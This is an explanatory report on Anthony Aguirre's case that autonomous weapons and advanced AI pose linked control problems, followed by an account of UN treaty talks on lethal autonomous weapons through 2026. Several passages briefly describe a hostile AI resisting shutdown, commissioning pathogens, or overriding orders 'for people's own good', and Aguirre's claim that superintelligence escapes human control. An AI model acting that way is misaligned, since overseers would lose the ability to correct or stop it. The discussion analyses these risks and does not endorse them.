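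Designers could partly resolve this dilemma by letting a weapon refuse orders to attack but not orders to stop. A refusal would then spare people who might otherwise have died, and the commander could still shut the weapon down. But a weapon that wrongly holds its fire can get its own side killed, and an enemy could learn which signals make it refuse. A government intent on atrocity could also remove its ability to refuse. Aguirre thinks it unlikely that armies would buy weapons able to disobey a direct order, which makes the loss of the human check the more pressing half of the problem.

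A weapon that acts lawfully may also be far harder to build than one that kills effectively. Aguirre suspects that lawful conduct may be "AGI-complete", meaning as hard as building AGI itself, because the weapon would have to judge complicated life-and-death situations. If so, armies could have weapons that kill reliably long before they have ones that can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

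The commenter, almost certainly Kyle Bogosian, replied that a moral dilemma in designing a weapon is no reason against building it. He said that different armies would resolve the dilemma differently, and that Aguirre had to show they would resolve it badly. He added that AGI will almost certainly have to make such decisions one day, so people had better work out how it should make them. Aguirre answered that whoever creates a new system for killing people has the duty to show that it complies with international law. This is a good legal answer, but it does not address the commenter's point about learning how AGI should make such decisions.

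### Is a ban good practice?

The commenter made that point most forcefully against the dry-run argument. He said that if autonomous weapons resemble AGI so closely, armies could learn from them how to build safe AI systems for dangerous settings, and a ban would prevent this. He wanted to prepare for safe development, writing, "We don’t want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI."

Aguirre wanted a different kind of practice, in which rival powers would agree on which decisions people may hand to machines and then enforce that agreement. He also thought a ban on every kind of autonomous weapon very unlikely, so engineers could still practise on non-lethal weapons and on defences. These points mostly answer the objection, but they also show that he expected the dry run to produce little technical knowledge, since nearly all of its value lay in diplomacy.

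The commenter also doubted the diplomatic value. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which are very simple autonomous weapons, since a mine explodes without anyone deciding whom to kill. He asked whether the treaty had taught anybody much about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and believed it had taught the world something about governing dangerous technology.

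The Biological Weapons Convention is a mixed precedent for controlling AGI. It made biological weapons disreputable, and no government now boasts of having them. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. If Aguirre is right about AGI, even one secret programme to build it could be fatal.

The commenter also suggested that governments could practise on something easier, such as civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. He or she predicted that agreement on AI weapons would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. Aguirre replied that if the alternatives were easier, it might be because little was at stake, and that "to first approximation, nobody cares" about an agreement on internet connectivity. He wanted to show that states can agree on something their armed forces care about.

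His argument therefore requires a problem that is hard enough to be useful practice but still easy enough for governments to solve. Autonomous weapons may have met both conditions in 2020, but the war in Ukraine has since made drones central to fighting, much as the commenter's prediction would suggest, and the UN talks suffered a setback in November 2026. If governments cannot agree on what Aguirre called the "easiest possible opportunity", that is a discouraging sign for agreements on AGI, and it gives people who think such agreements are hopeless a new example.

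Another reader questioned his account of how races end. Aguirre had written that a treaty would set a precedent by recognising that cooperation serves each participant's own interests. But two countries can both know they would be better off if neither built a weapon, and both build it anyway. Building gives each an advantage if the other holds back and avoids a disadvantage if the other builds, so each builds whatever it expects the other to do. Aguirre apologised for having written unclearly. Neither country can be sure that the other is keeping its promise, and a third reader pointed out that a country could probably work on autonomous weapons in secret more easily than on chemical or nuclear ones.

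On the other forum, critics attacked the demand for regulation itself. One thought that most regulation does more harm than good, and that FLI had campaigned for more of it with dramatic videos and little careful analysis, without showing that any particular rule would help. He and another critic saw little value in requiring a human in the loop, because that person could end up in an office pressing a "confirm" button all day without understanding what the system was doing. They also feared that a useless treaty would make people less willing to trust FLI and its allies when they later asked for rules on advanced AI.

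Aguirre replied that armies would have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not anyone campaigned, and that an international agreement would make better policies possible. He compared such an agreement to earlier arms control treaties and argued that a well-designed one would do little harm at worst, while having none could end in catastrophe. He also expected each agreement to make the next one easier. The critics were right that his case lacked detail. The 2020 essay proposes prohibiting slaughterbots first and suggests rules on tracking, attribution and human control for other weapons, but leaves the difficult cases in between to negotiators. Neither side had evidence about trust, and a treaty that visibly failed would probably hurt FLI more than either a good treaty or none.

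Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, have a simpler objection to treating such a ban as a first step, which is that it would not make any AI system better aligned. It would remove one means of doing harm, but a hostile AI could still hire people or commission a new pathogen. That is true, but if there were fewer armed machines, such a system would have fewer ways to resist being shut down. Aguirre did not claim that a treaty would solve alignment. He hoped that people who learned to be cautious with weapons would be as cautious with powerful AI elsewhere.

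### From weapons to superintelligence

By 2025, Aguirre was arguing about powerful AI directly. *Keep the Future Human* calls for governments to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and to prevent AGI until people can show that it is controllable. He says these are his own opinions, not FLI's official position, though he calls the two compatible.

Aguirre mentions weapons only in passing. His long list of ways AGI could disrupt civilisation includes helping terrorists and rogue states to use biological, chemical, cyber and autonomous weapons, and an arms race in AI-powered weapons and command systems. He doubts that regulation would stop governments from putting powerful AI into weapons, and writes that any AI used in them must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". He does not mention slaughterbots or call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

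Aguirre asks what happens to war when generals must constantly defer to AI, or put it in charge, to avoid giving the enemy a decisive advantage. He imagines an officer whose AI system works many times faster than any person and repeatedly gives good advice, but the officer can't follow how it reaches its results. He asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". This is the pressure for speed from the 2020 essay, now applied to whole command systems and to company chief executives. Critics of a weapons treaty had raised nearly the same point as an objection to keeping a human in the loop, and Aguirre had resisted it then.

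Aguirre sees the same problem of obedience in chatbots as in weapons. He approves when ChatGPT refuses to help someone mix a poison, but he points out that it is disobeying its user. He reasons that a superhuman system will either obey some human command completely or sometimes act against explicit orders, perhaps for what it takes to be people's own good. In the second case, people are not in control of it.

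Aguirre's proposal for controlling advanced AI has little in common with a weapons treaty. He thinks the most dangerous systems are those that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. A slaughterbot is autonomous and may be very good at its task, but it can do only one thing, so it isn't the kind of AI he most wants to stop. He proposes limiting the computing used to produce an AI model to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the computing used to run one to 10²⁰ operations per second. Inspectors could enforce both limits because only a few companies make the necessary chips. An international agency like the one that monitors nuclear material could oversee the limits.

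None of this would detect a slaughterbot, which the 2020 essay describes as little more than a tiny drone, a bullet and smartphone parts. Inspectors looking for such weapons would learn little about monitoring data centres. Controlling these weapons is least useful as practice for checking that others are keeping their promises, which is the hardest part of stopping a race.

As a political precedent, however, a ban on some autonomous weapons fits Aguirre's later aims better than his earlier ones. The commenter objected in 2020 that nobody wanted to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI. Aguirre now wants such a ban, at least for the time being, and it would help his case if the great powers had already agreed not to build a useful military technology.

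In his 2025 paper *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent AI would take power away from the people who build it instead of giving them more. He uses the term "meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons use for the standard they want, and defines it as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control is essentially unattainable with superintelligence, partly because it sets people against something faster and more strategic than they are.

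Designers and armies could meet a standard of meaningful human control over weapons, but applying that standard to superintelligence gives a reason not to build it at all. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, summarised Aguirre's 2025 paper as a warning that even if people survive, they will have given away their power without meaning to. The paper also argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because Aguirre expected the winner to lose control of the superintelligence. This is a stronger form of the 2020 argument that the winner of an arms race might find itself in a more dangerous world.

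### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a contract dispute involved both autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Defense Department use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, but it did not rule out such weapons permanently. The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's other business with the armed forces, and Anthropic went to court.

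The dispute supports Aguirre's claim that the two issues are connected, since the department wanted to use a general-purpose model from a company that is trying to build far more powerful ones. It also involved a question he had raised in 2020 about who decides what people may hand over to a machine. He had expected states to settle that question by treaty and had seen little corporate interest in the subject, but in this case a company tried to set a limit itself and its government punished it for doing so.

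Anthropic's objection also covers only the first half of Aguirre's parallel, the danger from incompetence. A more reliable model would remove that objection but make the danger from competence worse. The two technologies also haven't fully merged. A small drone that recognises a target and flies into it doesn't need a model like Claude, so armies could still build slaughterbots even if every AI company refused as Anthropic did.

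## The campaign for a treaty at the United Nations

In his 2020 essay, Aguirre proposed that governments prohibit well-defined classes of autonomous weapons, starting with slaughterbots, and leave most defensive systems alone. For the weapons in between, he wanted rules on who may acquire them, how to track them, how to establish who launched an attack, and how much control people must keep.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls for a ban on weapons that target people, weapons that are highly unpredictable and weapons that function beyond meaningful human control, and for regulation of the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended almost the same thing since 2021. It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all others, for example by limiting what they may attack, for how long and over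 how wide an area. The institute's additional ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control probably adds little, because people usually can't predict the behaviour of a weapon they can't meaningfully control.

FLI's summary leaves out Aguirre's ideas on tracking and attribution, which matter to his argument because he worried most about small states that buy slaughterbots and about victims who cannot identify their attackers. The Red Cross proposal comes from the law of war, which works best on identifiable armies.

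### Objections to a ban

Governments that oppose a ban mainly argue that the weapons are useful. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises a working paper of 4 November 2026 in which the United States argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The war in Ukraine has added a practical reason, since jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is harder to stop.

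Campaigners answer that a two-part treaty would leave armies most of what they want. Weapons that attack radar stations or tanks, for example, could stay legal under restrictions. They also note that CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war, and that 111 states have since joined that protocol. But no army depended on blinding lasers, whereas small drones that attack soldiers are now central to a major war. An army that accepted the ban could still use such drones with human pilots, but it would be worse off when the enemy jammed them. The campaigners' reply is therefore convincing for most autonomous weapons and weakest for the anti-personnel ones Aguirre wanted to prohibit first.

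Verification is harder still, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different software. An inspector who examines a drone cannot know what software it will run later. Supporters of a treaty reply that the laser protocol has no inspectors either, and that manufacturers could check their customers, as chemical companies do. Such checks would make it riskier to build up or sell a large secret stockpile, but they would not detect a government using a software update to make its existing drones autonomous during a war.

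According to a United Nations transcript, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that includes a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. This greatly weakens opponents' objection that nobody knows what a ban would cover. Under the description, such a system can identify, select and attack targets without its operator intervening, and can kill. The description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the particular target and when to attack it. A soldier who picks out one tank and lets a drone fly the last stretch by itself has therefore presumably not used an autonomous weapon, but one who sends the drone to destroy any tank in a valley has.

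According to the same report, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets and where and how long they are used, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too much. These measures are useful, but the Red Cross pointed out that the experts had agreed on no prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but is not in the final text. States may also be less flexible about the definition once it determines which weapons they have to give up.

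### Letters, a pledge and lobbying

FLI began its campaign in 2015 with an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. The letter, which now has 34,378 signatories, warned that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and called for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. A 2018 pledge with 5,218 signatories goes further, holding that a machine should never take the decision to end a human life. Aguirre's 2020 case rests mainly on other grounds, so someone could accept it without accepting the pledge.

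These numbers show that many people in the field object to the weapons, but they are weak evidence of whether governments will act. Much of FLI's later work has aimed to persuade diplomats. The institute publishes an introductory guide for them and runs a database of autonomous weapons on sale or in development.

FLI is separate from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, although journalists often quote the two side by side. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, started in 2013, before FLI existed, and emphasises human rights and what it calls digital dehumanisation more than FLI does. Both want a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it.

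On 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in New York, FLI cosponsored a forum with six governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines), the Red Cross, the UN's human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that speakers urged CCW members to begin negotiating in November. More than 70 states had already said they were willing to negotiate. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, added that the rules must assure states that restraint will not undermine their security, a condition campaigners tend to mention less.

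Anna Hehir, who leads FLI's work on military AI, said there that states "have already agreed by consensus to a draft text". This overstated the agreement. States had agreed on elements that a text might contain, and only after leaving out the prohibitions FLI cares about most.

### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The CCW is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The United States or Russia could therefore let the other members adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and not join it. But members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol's adoption, or even the start of negotiations. A state might do so because a protocol it never joins can still make its weapons disreputable and its allies reluctant to help use them.

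The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and no state has a veto. It has backed work on autonomous weapons by large margins every time, though its resolutions do not bind states. UN records show that in 2024, 166 states voted in favour, 3 voted against (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) and 15 abstained. The record for December 2025 shows 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining.

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. In November 2025 it voted 156 to 5 in favour, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft that called on CCW members to move to negotiations, according to 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.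 Support is as broad as ever, but the United States did not vote against in 2024, and its opposition matters more than a few extra votes in favour.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and members never adopted an agenda. They also worked for a week without agreed rules of procedure.

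At the talks, the United States wanted a non-binding text, which it said states could update as technology changed and put into practice without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year, and argued that diplomats should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating it, rather than discuss them all again first. The talks came to focus on a slower proposal, for a protocol by 2028.

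| Plan | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

By midweek, supporters of a binding result had a large majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, about three-quarters of the CCW's 128 members. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), put the figure at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures.

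The majority then gave way almost word by word. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article that openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening the key parts of the 2028 proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording in dispute. The changes went on until early Saturday:

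1. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols under it.
2. That became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same thing without the presumption.
3. At about two in the morning the text said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
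4. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to any negotiations. Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference. His Peruvian colleague, Elmer Schialer Salcedo, helped him draft the mandate, and Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports that the two countries worked closely together to find a compromise.

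The conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it is to report on the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group next meets on 1 March 2027.

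### Progress or an "empty agreement"

Thöni presented the result as the launch of work on an international instrument. He told AFP, as reported in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), that the coming talks would have to determine which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a significant step forward and a sign that progress is still possible despite geopolitical tension. In September, before the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told the New York forum that the experts' report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". Given that timing, her remark supports the step-by-step approach in general rather than the November text.

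The Future of Life Institute rejected the outcome of the negotiations within hours. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years, and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". Aguirre presumably agrees, but the statement is Tegmark's. Tegmark also said that slaughterbots "are killing innocent civilians", which again goes further than the public evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

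Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as watered down, and Human Rights Watch was also disappointed. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, though it was somewhat encouraged by how many states had spoken in favour of negotiating.

The new mandate is a little better than the one it replaces. In 2023, members told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW 2025). Now the group has to write the instrument itself. Løvold says that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, but the United States had asked for five years and a guarantee that the text would not be binding, and it got neither.

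Tegmark is nevertheless right about the main problem. The experts must adopt their 2028 report by consensus, so the states that refused a binding mandate in November can block a binding protocol then. The decision gives them no new reason to agree. "Empty" is too strong only because a finished draft would be worth having even if states took it to a forum other than the CCW.

### Taking the issue elsewhere

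In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that if consensus failed, states could still make a formal proposal under the convention's articles. A majority of members can then call a conference on a new protocol. The conference would probably follow the same practice of deciding by consensus, though, which would let the objecting states block a protocol there too.

Tegmark's call for "an assembly where their voices will be heard" seems to refer to the General Assembly, which can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. Willing governments can also negotiate outside the UN. After CCW members refused to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban, and they completed the Ottawa Treaty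 in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and governments agreed on a treaty in 2008.

The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions both worked better than sceptics expected. Members of the Ottawa Treaty on landmines destroyed millions of mines, and for years even most countries outside it stopped exporting them. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and the war in Ukraine has weakened both. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. A June paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reports that countries outside it have used, transferred and produced more of the weapons, causing new casualties.

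日本時事新聞 defends Japan's preference for "effective rules" on autonomous weapons that all the major powers accept, arguing that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. Campaigners reply that waiting for those governments gives them a permanent veto, and that a treaty can change what even non-members consider acceptable. Their experience with landmines supports this in peacetime, but gives less reason to expect restraint from countries that expect an invasion.

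A treaty without the great powers would do very little about the accidental escalation between nuclear-armed states that worried Aguirre, because those states would not be members. It could do more to keep slaughterbots from small states and the groups they might supply, if the countries that make and export cheap drones joined. China, the largest maker of small commercial drones, abstained in the October vote.
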